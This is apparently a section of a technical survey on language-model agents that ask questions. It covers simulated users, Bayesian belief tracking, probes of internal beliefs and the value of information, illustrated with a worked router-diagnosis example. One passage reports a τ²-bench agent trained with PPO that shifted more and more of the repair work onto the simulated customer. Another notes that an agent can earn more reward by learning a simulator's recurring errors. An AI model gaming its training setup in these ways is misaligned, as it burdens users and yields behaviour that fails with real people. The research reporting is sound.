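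None of the main training studies used people. One of them, *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026), trains agents on Twenty Questions and rewards them when the probability they assign to the secret word rises. This section also covers two tasks not yet introduced: FloDial, in which the agent troubleshoots a problem that a user reports, and τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent can also operate software.

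| Study | Task | Answerer during training |
|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues (2025) | Number guessing, circuits, film preferences | Program |
| Zou and colleagues (2025) | Situation puzzles | Qwen2.5-14B as judge |
| Zou and colleagues (2026) | Preference estimation | Program |
| Zou and colleagues (2026) | MediQ, FloDial | Qwen2.5-14B as patient or user |
| Zou and colleagues (2026) | τ²-bench | GPT-4o as user, plus software tools |
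| Li and colleagues | Clarifying a request | GPT-4o, told the true intent |
| Auzina and colleagues | Twenty Questions | Qwen3-14B |

The designer also decides which answers are possible. *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?* (2025) uses a version of Battleship in which one player asks questions and a partner who sees the whole board answers them. The partner may say only "yes" or "no", because otherwise the first player could ask for the coordinates of all the ships. This rule caps each answer at one bit of information.

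### How simulated users depart from the intended model

Li and colleagues checked the replies of two small user simulators on eight ambiguous financial questions. The simulators were given the user's intended meaning and only had to pass it on. A 7-billion-parameter model did so in all eight cases, while a 3-billion-parameter model did so in one. In one of its failures, the smaller model was asked which expense the user meant and replied "Research and development" instead of selling and administrative expenses.

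An agent can allow for wrong answers if it knows how common they are. The earlier value of 0.857 for b(A), after one yes to "Is it A?", assumes that answers are right 90% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, b(A) should be 0.5.

A refusal such as "I cannot answer" is a third possible observation, beside "yes" and "no". It is evidence about the state if it is more likely in some states than in others. Suppose the answerer in the router example refuses half the time when the cause is D and a tenth of the time otherwise. A single refusal raises b(D) from 0.1 to 0.357. If refusals are equally likely in every state, a refusal uses up a turn without changing the belief.

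In MediQ, the simulated patient can reply that it cannot answer. If such a patient works from a written case record, it has to give this reply whenever the record lacks the answer, even where a real patient would know it. Training with this simulated patient could teach an agent to ask about whatever case records usually contain.

If the router's answerer leaked the secret by replying "No, it's B" to "Is it A?", every question would work equally well and training would not favour good ones. Li and colleagues try to prevent such leaks with the simulator's prompt, which forbids numbers, limits replies to fewer than 20 words, and tells the simulator to reveal only the one detail the agent asks about. If the question is vague, the simulator must ask the agent to be more specific.

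These instructions amount to an observation model written in English. The last one guarantees that the agent gets no useful information from asking "Could you provide more context?", so it learns to ask for the year instead. A real user might well answer the vague question with the year.

In τ²-bench, the simulated customer can carry out repairs as well as answer questions. When Zou and colleagues (2026) trained an agent there with ordinary PPO, it increasingly told the customer what to fix and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but those that needed the agent's own tools remained hard. The strategy depends on a customer who is willing and able to follow the instructions.

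### Errors that recur

The router's answers are independent, so asking the same question again is useful. One yes to "Is it A or B?" raises the probability of that pair from 0.70 to 0.955:

0.7 × 0.9 / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1) = 0.955

A second yes raises the probability to 0.995. But if the answerer will always repeat its first answer to this question, as with the misunderstanding about "A" in the previous section, the second yes was certain to follow and adds no information. The first yes still gives 0.955, because the agent does not know whether this is one of the questions the answerer gets wrong. An agent that updates to 0.995 anyway puts its chance of error at 0.5% when it is really 4.5%.

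In one intermediate case, if the second answer has a 50% chance of copying the first and is otherwise a fresh attempt, two yeses give a probability of 0.973.

Language models make errors of this kind. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) calls an error "self-consistent" if the model's most probable answer is wrong and 15 more random samples all have the same meaning. A majority vote over repeated samples cannot correct such an error.

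A different question can help if its errors are independent of the first question's. After a yes to "A or B?", a yes to "Is it A?" raises the probability of A or B to 0.992 and of A alone to 0.915. Rewording the first question as "Is it C or D?" may not help, because an answerer with a wrong idea of the cause will probably get both versions wrong.

Putting every possible recurring error in the hidden state takes a lot of computation, because adding one yes-or-no fact for each of the 14 questions increases the router's four states to 65,536.

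Recurring errors also affect training, because they don't average out over many rollouts as independent errors do. If the simulator always gives the same false answer about a certain secret, the agent can earn more reward by learning that mistake, which will mislead it when another answerer answers correctly.

### Swapping the answerer

Auzina and colleagues tested whether their agent had adapted too closely to its training answerer, Qwen3-14B, by replacing it with larger models at test time and switching off some additional software checks. The baseline is the agent's 4-billion-parameter model before reinforcement learning.

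| Answerer at test time | Baseline success | Trained agent's success | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (used in training) | 13.34% | 35.65% | 22.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.49% | 31.18% | 13.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 16.48% | 37.64% | 21.2 |

The paper concludes that the success rates are robust. The trained agent stays well ahead with all three answerers, but its gain shrinks by more than a third with Qwen3-235B. Small differences may not mean much, since the paper's main results give 33.72% for the same agent with its training answerer. All three answerers are language models, and two belong to the same family, so this test cannot show how the agent would do with people.

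Li and colleagues instead changed the simulator used in their training method, which rewards a question when the reply raises the probability of the correct answer. F1 is the word-overlap score for the final answer.

| Simulator | F1, all queries | F1 after asking | Ambiguous queries on which the agent asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.783 | 0.752 | 85.6% |
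| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.677 | 0.536 | 46.2% |

The 7-billion-parameter simulator works almost as well as GPT-4o, so the method does not need an expensive simulator. The smallest simulator does much worse, consistent with the audit above, in which it misstated the user's intent in seven of eight cases. A good question that gets a wrong reply can earn no reward or a negative one, so the agent has less reason to ask.

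The choice of simulator also changes the scores of an agent that receives no further training. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of τ²-bench, and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent completed 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

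### Simulated users compared with people

*Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) noted that few studies had directly compared simulated and human users in interactive tasks. Two 2026 studies have since done so on τ-bench. Each task gives the customer written instructions, such as which order to return, and a program checks whether the agent has made the right changes to a database.

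In the larger study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulators play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable ones.

Simulators wrote longer and more polite messages and often gave more details at once:

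| Behaviour | People | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Short messages | 29.0% | 1.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Polite messages | 15.3% | 49.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | 19.1% (GPT-4o) |
| Names, order numbers and similar details per message | 2.6 | 4.8 (UserLM-8B) |

A customer who gives the name, email address and order number in the opening message has answered several questions before the agent can ask them. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode", and an agent trained in it would get little practice at asking. Success rates with UserLM-8B and three other simulators built to imitate people, however, were lower than with human users, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to these simulators' difficulty in following the instructions.

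The study also combines behaviour, success rates and customer ratings into a similarity score from 0 to 100. Separate groups of people score 92.7 when compared with one another, while the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scores 76.0. Outside the GPT series, stronger models are not reliably better simulators.

Seshadri and colleagues recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 retail tasks, with GPT-4o as the agent. The agent had already attempted each task five times with a simulated user, and they chose three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five. The average success rate with simulated users was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with American participants.

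The averages are similar, but simulated and human success differed more at particular levels. On tasks with 60% simulated success, the agent succeeded with only 39.0% of the American participants, and on tasks with 0%, it succeeded with 30.8%. Part of the difference at 0% could be due to chance in choosing the tasks, because a task with a true success rate of 20% will produce five failures in a row about a third of the time. Simulated and human success differed by an average of 15.1 points across the six levels.

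The difference was 11.7 points for white speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the Black speakers (39.4%) than with the white speakers (50.6%). Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant.

The human figures have a weakness too, because the participants were playing a role. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulators, and blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulators. Some participants may have misread or forgotten an instruction, whereas real customers know what they want, even if they explain it badly.

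Changing the prompts given to simulated users has had mixed results. In *Lost in Simulation*, telling simulated users to be less polite reduced the error for some of the worst-matched groups. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a prompt based on their findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some behaviours became more human, but the overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. They recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and then checking the conclusions with people on a smaller set of tasks.

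### Learning the observation model from records

A developer who has records of real conversations can estimate the observation model from them. If someone later confirmed the true cause of each router fault, the developer can simply count how often the answers were right. If the causes are unknown, agreement between repeated answers still gives some evidence of their accuracy. Two independent answers to the same question agree 82% of the time if each is right with probability 0.9, and 52% of the time if each is right with probability 0.6.

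Agreement between repeated answers is not enough to show how accurate an answerer is. An answerer that is wrong 90% of the time agrees with itself 82% of the time, the same rate as one that is wrong 10% of the time. An answerer that always repeats its errors agrees with itself 100% of the time and so appears to make none. The developer needs other evidence, such as whether the final diagnosis worked or how answerers usually behave.

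In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors*, Six, Panse and colleagues (2026) get that prior knowledge from a language model. Their method, Pinductor, learns from recorded actions, observations and rewards without seeing the hidden states. The language model receives a description of the task, a format for states and observations, and ten recorded episodes. It then writes a program for each unknown part of the POMDP: the starting states, the transitions, the observations and the rewards.

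To test these programs, Pinductor draws many possible starting states and moves each one forward using the recorded actions. At every step, it compares the observation that the program predicts, ô, with the recorded one, o. The program usually predicts a single exact observation, so one small mismatch would give the record a probability of zero. Pinductor avoids this by using a distance d between the two:

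O(o | s, a) ∝ exp(−d(ô, o) / κ)

κ sets how much error the model allows. For the router, the program could predict the truthful answer, with a distance of 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. Setting κ to 0.455 would then give the familiar probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

A state gains weight when it predicts the record well, and the programs score higher when the weighted states make the recorded observations more probable. The language model then receives the score, examples of failed predictions and situations in which its earlier programs disagree, and writes improved programs.

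Six and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds and two kinds of puzzle. In the grid worlds, planning with the learned models worked about as well as planning with models from an earlier method that had access to the hidden states. In a grid world with lava, the agent won 8% of episodes with the first set of programs and 83% with the full method, which corrects the programs repeatedly. In a block-stacking puzzle, the agent won 60% of episodes, compared with 100% for the method with access to hidden states. Six and colleagues attribute part of this gap to the recorded episodes, which did not establish what the gripper does at the end of the row.

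Conversation would be harder to model because someone would have to define a distance between two free-text replies, and records from an old agent contain little evidence about questions it never asked. Recurring errors would also remain a problem. The formula treats each mismatch as independent, so unless the designer's state format can represent a lasting misunderstanding, the learned model will count a repeated wrong answer as new evidence each time.

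## How the belief is updated, and what language models do instead

Suppose the router agent asks "Is it A or B?" and the answer is yes. Bayes' rule then determines exactly one new belief from the agent's starting belief and the observation model. A language model receives only text, so it has to reach that belief another way.

### The update on the router

There are two ways to calculate the probability that the cause is s and the answer is o. Starting from the cause, it is the belief in s times the probability of that answer if s is true, or b(s) O(o | s, a). Starting from the answer, it is the overall probability of o times the new belief in s. The two results must be equal, so the new belief is

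b′(s) = O(o | s, a) b(s) / Σₛ′ O(o | s′, a) b(s′)

| Cause | Old belief | Probability of "yes" | Product | New belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.545 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.409 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.015 |

The products add up to 0.66, the overall probability of hearing yes, and dividing each product by 0.66 makes the new values sum to 1. The answer leaves the odds of A against B at 4 to 3, because both causes made a yes equally likely. It multiplies the odds of A against C by nine, from 2 to 1 to 18 to 1.

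If the agent then asks "Is it A?" and hears no, the same calculation gives 0.118, 0.794, 0.059 and 0.029. B is now by far the most likely, although the agent never asked about B alone.

The formula assumes that the latent state stays fixed and that each answer depends only on the state and the question. If the state can change, as in the earlier example of a fault that might have been replaced, a prediction step first uses the transition probabilities to move belief between states. With n states, the correction for the answer takes about n multiplications and the prediction step up to n², so a computer can handle thousands of states easily. The harder problem in a real conversation is that nobody supplies the prior or the observation model.

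*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) measures one way in which models depart from Bayes' rule. A model assigns a probability to each possible answer to a problem, and then a user or a tool proposes one of those answers. The model's new probabilities behave like the old ones raised to a power, with an extra boost for the proposed answer. Under Bayes' rule the power would be 1, but on arithmetic problems it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models.

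In the router example, suppose a tool proposes A and would be equally likely to do so wrongly under any other true cause. The odds of B against D should then stay at 3:1. Raising them to a power of 0.5 shrinks them to about 1.7:1, so the agent loses part of what it knew about causes the tool didn't mention. The power was lower for a tool's output than for a user's sentence proposing the same value, so the tool's output displaced more of the model's earlier view.

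### Carrying the belief from turn to turn

Most agents reread the full transcript before each action. This preserves all the information, but the amount of text they read grows quickly. If each turn adds 200 tokens, an agent reads 38,000 tokens of history over 20 turns and about four times as many over 40.

Another weakness, described in *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026), is that a model may act differently on two transcripts that justify the same belief but differ as text, for example in the order of the answers.

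#### A rewritten summary

*PABU* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) replaces the transcript with a short structured note. The note contains the user's request, a phrase describing the current stage of the task, the actions already tried at this stage, the actions now available, and any earlier observations worth keeping. At each turn, the model uses a single call to decide whether to keep the last observation, name the current stage and choose the next action. For the router, the note might read "separating A from B; already asked 'A or B?'; answer yes". It would not contain the number 0.545, and Jiang and colleagues state that their belief is not a probability distribution.

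The model learns to write these notes from recorded successful episodes. Another language model marks the actions that were essential to success, describes the stages and labels the observations that mattered later. When a recorded action was not essential, training replaces it with the next essential one.

With this method, an 8-billion-parameter model completed 81.0% of tasks across eight simulated environments, compared with 65.4% for the best earlier model trained on the same episodes. That comparison mixes a better belief format with better training actions. A further experiment on household tasks, with a 1-billion-parameter model, separates them:

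| Actions used in training | What the agent reads | Success | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All recorded actions | Full history | 48.5% | 1.67 million |
| Essential actions only | Full history | 80.5% | 1.39 million |
| Non-essential actions replaced | Full history | 84.5% | 1.02 million |
| Non-essential actions replaced | PABU note | 90.0% | 0.50 million |

Better actions account for 36 points of the improvement and the note for 5.5. The note also halves the model's input, but the model writes 72% more text.

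Household tasks involve little guessing about a hidden fact. Wordle, where the agent guesses a secret word and learns which letters fit, is the environment closest to the router example. The 8-billion-parameter PABU model succeeded at Wordle 40% of the time, twice as often as the best earlier model trained on the same episodes, while GPT-4-Turbo reached 88% without this training. An agent that keeps a note instead of a transcript also can't recover an observation it has discarded if that observation later turns out to matter.

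#### Written probabilities

An agent can instead write a probability for each hypothesis after every answer and carry the numbers forward. This uses few tokens if the list of hypotheses is short. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compares two ways of producing the numbers for yes-or-no forecasting questions. In one, the model reads the new evidence and writes a revised probability. In the other, the model gives two ratings from 0 to 10, one for how typical the evidence would look if the event were going to happen and one for how typical it would look if it were not, and a program applies Bayes' rule to the ratings.

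The second method uses the language model only to supply the observation model, and computes the update with the formula. The prompt for rating the evidence must leave out the current probability, or the prior may influence the ratings and be counted twice. The method also over-counts related evidence. Two news reports based on the same press release would each shift the probability by the full amount, as would each repeated yes from a router answerer that always repeats its errors.

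#### A separate program

Chattopadhayay and Halder do the whole update outside the language model. Their Belief-State Engine stores the transition and observation probabilities as tables, applies Bayes' rule after every observation, and sends the model only the list of states with their probabilities, never the transcript. They prove that such an agent acts on the belief alone, as the theory of POMDPs requires, but they do not prove that it chooses good actions.

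They tested it with GPT-4o on a problem with a tiger behind one of two doors. The agent with the engine opened the right door in 38 of 40 episodes, after listening 1.45 times on average. One comparison agent saw only the latest observation and another kept its belief in ordinary words. Both opened a door immediately in every episode, and each chose correctly in 32. The result suggests that the model gathers more evidence when it has explicit probabilities, but the engine's advantage was only six episodes, and in a separate run of 25 episodes the same engine succeeded 84% of the time. On a simulated network attack with 64 states, the agent with the belief in words had the highest average return (7.87 against −2.80 for the engine), but returns varied too much to show which of the two was better. The abstract lists six comparison agents and a replication on an open-weights model, but the experiments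 cover only two of the six and omit the replication.

Someone has to write the engine's tables, and if they are wrong, the engine will still calculate from them as if they were correct. A program that has correct tables for the tiger problem could also compute the best action itself. Chattopadhayay and Halder planned to include two planners that do this but did not run them, so it is unclear what the language model adds. In a conversation, the engine would also have to turn each reply into one of its listed observations. If a user answers "Yes, and it started after I changed the cable", the table has an entry only for the "yes".

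### SeekerGym: a belief about what is missing

*SeekerGym* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a search task for which nobody could write such tables. The agent receives a document's abstract and has to retrieve the document's passages by issuing queries. The documents are 120 Wikipedia articles, averaging 46 passages each, and 80 surveys of machine learning research, averaging 103.

The state consists of the passages and a record of which ones the agent has found. A query returns every passage whose numerical representation is similar enough to the query's. The record only grows, and nothing else in the state changes. The reward, given at the end, is completeness, the proportion of passages found.

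Kim and colleagues consider an explicit belief intractable because 46 passages allow more than 70 trillion possible records and the observations are free text. The record is hardly hidden, since the agent sees each passage it retrieves. But the agent does not know how many passages remain or what they contain, so the state space is open, as in the situation puzzles. The agent therefore uses text as its belief when it writes queries. Separately, the model gives a single estimate of completeness, which a user could consult before ending the search.

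They compared three texts. The raw version contains every query and result. The deduplicated version contains each retrieved passage once and no queries. The third shows the article's true outline with the missing passages marked. The paper calls this an "oracle belief", but it is privileged information about the document, not the belief of an exact Bayesian reasoner. These are the proportions of Wikipedia passages that four of the six models found:

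| Model | Raw history | Deduplicated passages | Outline with gaps marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 27.5% | 41.0% | 57.6% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 24.2% | 38.5% | 52.8% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 30.2% | 42.5% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26.1% | 37.9% | 42.2% |

Removing repetition helped every model by about 12 to 14 points, even though it also removed the agent's record of its own queries. With the raw history, the queries soon became too similar. The gain from the outline varied more, from 4 to 17 points, so some models were much better than others at using a description of what they lacked.

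For four of the six models, the completeness estimates were less accurate than guessing the average completeness every time. All six overestimated completeness when they had found almost nothing. Kim and colleagues corrected for this by measuring the errors on documents with known answers and adding a margin wide enough to cover the truth 90% of the time. The margin was 38 percentage points for the best model, GPT-oss-120b, and 74 for the worst, Gemini 2.0 Flash. So when GPT-oss-120b estimates that it has found everything, the interval still extends down to 62%.

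### Reading a belief out of a model

After the answer "yes" to "Is it A or B?", the correct b(A) is 0.545. To find the model's value for b(A), a researcher can ask it to write a probability, examine the probability it gives to "A" as its next word, or search its activations, the numbers it computes internally. These methods can give three different values for the same model and transcript.

A probability written by a language model is generated text, and a small change in the request can change it. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) discusses a model that gives an event a 60% chance but rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds, which would be profitable at that probability. Such contradictions are much rarer in the most capable models. In weaker ones, the different responses sometimes seem to reflect one underlying quantity, expressed on mismatched scales. The stated probability also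 depends on when the model is asked, because its estimates change as it reasons.

A token probability measures how likely the model is to give a particular answer. A model rewarded in training for correct diagnoses should name A whenever A is the most likely cause, so it could give the token "A" a probability close to 1 while b(A) is only 0.545. The order of the options also affects the token probabilities. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) asks each multiple-choice question several times, with each option taking each position once, and averages the results.

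A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the true state from the model's activations. Its accuracy shows that the activations contain information about the state, but its output can also reflect information from its own training data. Suppose the activations record only that the answer to "A or B?" was yes. A probe trained on many router episodes with known causes would still learn to output 0.545, 0.409, 0.030 and 0.015, because those are the frequencies of the causes after a yes, even if the language model had no information about how common each fault is.

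Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, checked for this problem in models playing games with hidden information, such as a poker variant in which each player holds a secret card. Probes were more accurate than the models' written estimates in four of five comparisons. In the fifth, a secret-word game, the usual kind of probe was not feasible. The researchers then trained equally simple classifiers directly on the facts in the prompt. These classifiers were nearly as accurate as the probes when the hidden quantity was how often an opponent chose each action, which is little more than a count. They performed near chance when the hidden quantity was the opponent's type, so the language model must have done some of the inference itself.

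The probabilities a model writes may not even be consistent with each other. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models for the probabilities of related events and checked for contradictions, such as two exclusive outcomes whose probabilities add up to 1.1. When each question came in a separate chat, almost every combination of model and probability rule failed in more than half of the scenarios. When all the questions came in the same chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in three of 30 scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one. The models apparently have no stored belief that they use in every chat, but they can keep their probabilities consistent when they see their earlier answers.

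The right measure of a question-asking agent's belief depends on what the measure is for. A user deciding whether to trust a diagnosis sees the written probability, while a developer looking for information the agent isn't using needs a probe. Researchers testing for Bayesian updating have to specify which measure they use.

### Tests of Bayesian updating

One such test needs no correct answer to compare with. Before the agent hears the reply to "A or B?", b(A) is 0.4. With probability 0.66 it will rise to 0.545, and with probability 0.34 it will fall to 0.118. The average of the two is

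0.66 × 0.545 + 0.34 × 0.118 = 0.40

A Bayesian reasoner can't expect its belief to move in a particular direction, because if it did, it should have changed the belief already. The belief is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested for this property in in-context learning, where a model predicts new data from a list of examples. If the model generates further data itself and adds them to the list, its predictions should not drift on average. They found violations in three experiments, and the models' uncertainty did not shrink with more data as it should. They concluded that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

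That study used artificial examples, such as sequences of random numbers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in its context. Its average probabilities drifted for about five answers and then settled. Giving it five independently sampled answers at the start removed most of the drift.

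Passing this test is weak evidence of good updating, because an agent that ignores every reply has a constant belief, which is a martingale. Stronger tests compare the size of each change with the size that the evidence justifies. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) made this comparison for models from five families, all trained only to predict text, and found that larger and more capable models were more consistent with the theorem.

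Samanta and colleagues compared the token probabilities of seven models with exact Bayesian values after each new piece of evidence. In one task, the model receives up to 50 film ratings from an unknown user, identifies which of four types the user belongs to, and predicts the user's rating of another film. The distance between the model's distribution and the exact one is scored from 0 (identical) to 100 (no overlap). A router agent that ignored the "yes" answer to "A or B?" would score 25.

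| Model | Distance for user type | Distance for predicted rating |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 61.4 | 28.1 |
| Llama 70B | 45.4 | 53.0 |
| Qwen 3B | 61.3 | 36.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 47.3 | 65.7 |

The larger models identified the user better but predicted the rating worse. Some gap between the models and the exact calculation is unavoidable, because the calculation used each type's full distribution of ratings while the models were given only averages. That does not explain why larger models did better on one measure and worse on the other. In a simpler task with a biased coin, small models changed their estimates too little, and larger ones often changed them too much.

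Taking part in the conversation could also make the estimates worse. In a medical task, the models judged urgency from the same symptoms, either by reading them in order or by exchanging messages with a simulated patient who reported them accurately. Conversation lowered the probability of the correct urgency level by 5 to 17 percentage points in five of the seven models. The two largest models showed no clear difference.

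All seven models come from older families, and they gave their probabilities without reasoning first. Filbry and colleagues tested newer models with and without reasoning, on Twenty Questions with 40 secret animals and on an invented science called ProteinWorld. In ProteinWorld, the agent must identify one of eight protein classes by choosing among six kinds of experiment. The prompt gives the prior and all the probabilities needed for an exact update, so the model has to calculate the update but doesn't have to guess how reliable the evidence is.

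Without reasoning, all five models tested diverged from the exact belief within a few experiments. By the end, their belief in the truth was at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal agent. The ideal agent also chose its own experiments, so the difference reflects poor action selection as well as poor belief tracking.

Reasoning removed most of the error. In the simpler version of ProteinWorld, the models came close to the exact belief after any number of experiments, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent. The remaining mistakes were arithmetic errors. In Twenty Questions, Gemma's updates stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. The standard there is lower because the exact calculation uses the model's own estimates of the answers for each animal, so a model could pass even if its estimates were wrong, for example that penguins can fly.

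A harder version of ProteinWorld requires an integral with no exact solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this and proposed a simulation, but without a way to run code it sometimes invented the simulation's output. When it could run Python, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent.

These results weaken the case for always using a separate program to do the update. A current model with reasoning and code can do the calculation itself when it has the prior and the observation model. But neither reasoning nor code provides information such as how often a particular patient misremembers a symptom.

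### Information that does not guide the action

An agent can also have the right information and act against it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the value of each available action instead of the hidden state. In their first environment, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid, sees only the four neighbouring cells, and remembers the obstacles it has found. The value of a move depends on how far it leaves the agent from the goal on the map revealed so far. In the second, WebShop, the agent searches a simulated shop for a product that fits a description. They estimated the value of clicking on a product by letting the model continue 40 times from that point and averaging the rewards.

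In both environments, the probes often identified the better action when the model chose a worse one. The reverse was much rarer. Luo and colleagues then altered the activations during each episode to push the model towards the action the probe preferred:

| Environment and model | Model wrong, probe right | Model right, probe wrong | Result before and after the push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.3% | 1.8% | 14% → 30% success |
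| Grid, GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 0.1% | 58% → 64% success |
| Grid, Qwen2.5-32B | 34.2% | 0.2% | 59% → 68% success |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-7B | 43.9% | 8.3% | 0.473 → 0.501 reward |
| WebShop, GPT-OSS-20B | 39.8% | 12.7% | 0.417 → 0.458 reward |
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-32B | 39.8% | 9.5% | 0.358 → 0.452 reward |

The first two columns are weak evidence on their own, because the probe learned from labelled examples that the model never saw. The push is better evidence because it changes the model's behaviour from inside. Moving the activations along the direction that the probe reads had little consistent effect. Learning how the activations normally differ between a good action and a bad one, and adding that difference in the later layers, worked better. The information may therefore influence the choice in a different place from where a researcher can read it.

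The gains in the grid may come partly from a safeguard. When the controlled model proposed a move into a known obstacle or off the map, the controller replaced it with the best valid move. The method also requires access to the model's activations and to training data for each task, so it cannot work on a model available only through a company's interface.

Sobotka and colleagues found a similar gap for beliefs about hidden facts. The model would have received a higher payoff in about 95% of games if it had chosen the best action for the belief that their probes decoded. When they wrote the decoded belief into the prompt, it influenced the model's actions more strongly, but payoffs did not consistently rise.

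## Choosing the next question and deciding when to stop

An agent with a correct belief still has to decide whether to ask another question and which one to ask. The router agent has 14 questions to choose from, and their ranking depends on whether the goal is to reduce its uncertainty or to improve its diagnosis.

### Information gain and the value of information

Entropy measures the uncertainty in a belief, in bits:

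H(b) = −Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

It is 0 when the agent is certain and 2 when four causes are equally likely. The router's starting belief has an entropy of 1.846 bits. The information gain of question a is the expected fall in entropy,

IG(b, a) = H(b) − Σₒ P(o | b, a) H(bₒ)

where bₒ is the belief after answer o. There is an easier way to calculate the same number. Take the entropy of the answer and subtract the entropy the answer would still have, on average, if the agent already knew the cause. For the router, the amount to subtract is always 0.469 bits, because one answer in ten is false. The answer to "B or C?" is equally likely to be yes or no, so its entropy is 1 bit and the question gains 0.531 bits.

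The value of information is the expected improvement in the final decision. With a reward of 1 for naming the right cause, it is the expected chance of success after the answer minus the chance of success now:

VoI(b, a) = Σₒ P(o | b, a) maxₛ bₒ(s) − maxₛ b(s)

| Question | Chance of "yes" | Information gain (bits) | Success after this question | Value of information | Success after this and the best second question |
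|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "B or C?" | 0.50 | 0.531 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.810 |
| "A?" | 0.42 | 0.512 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.765 |
| "A or B?" | 0.66 | 0.456 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.810 |
| "B?" | 0.34 | 0.456 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.765 |
| "D?" | 0.18 | 0.211 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.684 |

"A or B?" and "B?" have the same information gain but different values. A and B are the two most likely causes, and after "B?" the agent names B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. A "yes" to "A or B?" leaves the odds between A and B at 4 to 3, so the agent still names A. That question helps only when the answer is no, because the agent then names C instead.

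Apart from any penalty for asking, the value of information is never negative for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly, because the agent can always ignore the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) prove this from the convexity of the value function in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*. They also point out that the value is zero if the agent would act the same way whatever the answer.

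### When to stop

Suppose each question costs 0.1 because it takes up the user's time. A simple rule is to ask only if the value of the best question exceeds its cost. The agent then behaves as follows:

| Answers so far | Most probable cause | Value of the best next question | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A (0.40) | 0.23 | Ask "B or C?" |
| "B or C?" no | A (0.72) | 0.09 | Name A |
| "B or C?" yes | B (0.54) | 0.27 | Ask "B?" |
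| "B or C?" yes, "B?" yes | B (0.91) | 0 | Name B |
| "B or C?" yes, "B?" no | C (0.69) | 0.07 | Name C |

This agent is right 76.5% of the time and asks 1.5 questions on average, for a net reward of 0.615. If it always asked two questions, it would be right 81% of the time, but its net reward would fall to 0.61.

In the fourth row, asking "B?" again would still gain 0.187 bits, but it has no value because no single answer could make another cause more likely than B. An agent that asks until its entropy falls below a threshold ignores both whether another answer could change its diagnosis and how many points a wrong diagnosis would lose. If a wrong diagnosis lost 10 points, the value in the second row would be 0.99 instead of 0.09, and the agent should keep asking.

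### Looking further ahead

The simple rule treats the next question as the last, which sometimes makes the agent stop too early. In the second row of the table, naming A has an expected reward of 0.72. Asking "D?" and then naming a cause has an expected reward of 0.81 − 0.1 = 0.71, so the agent stops. But the agent could ask "D?" and then ask a second question only if the answer is yes, which happens 24% of the time. That plan succeeds 85.9% of the time, and its questions subtract 0.124 on average, for a net reward of 0.734.

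An agent that looks only one question ahead can also choose the wrong question. "B?" is better than "A or B?" when the agent can ask one question, but worse when it can ask two. Choosing by information gain works well here because "B or C?", the question with the highest gain, is among the best in both cases.

A full plan allows for every later question. The best achievable value satisfies the Bellman equation,

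V(b) = maxₐ [ ρ(b, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(bₒ) ]

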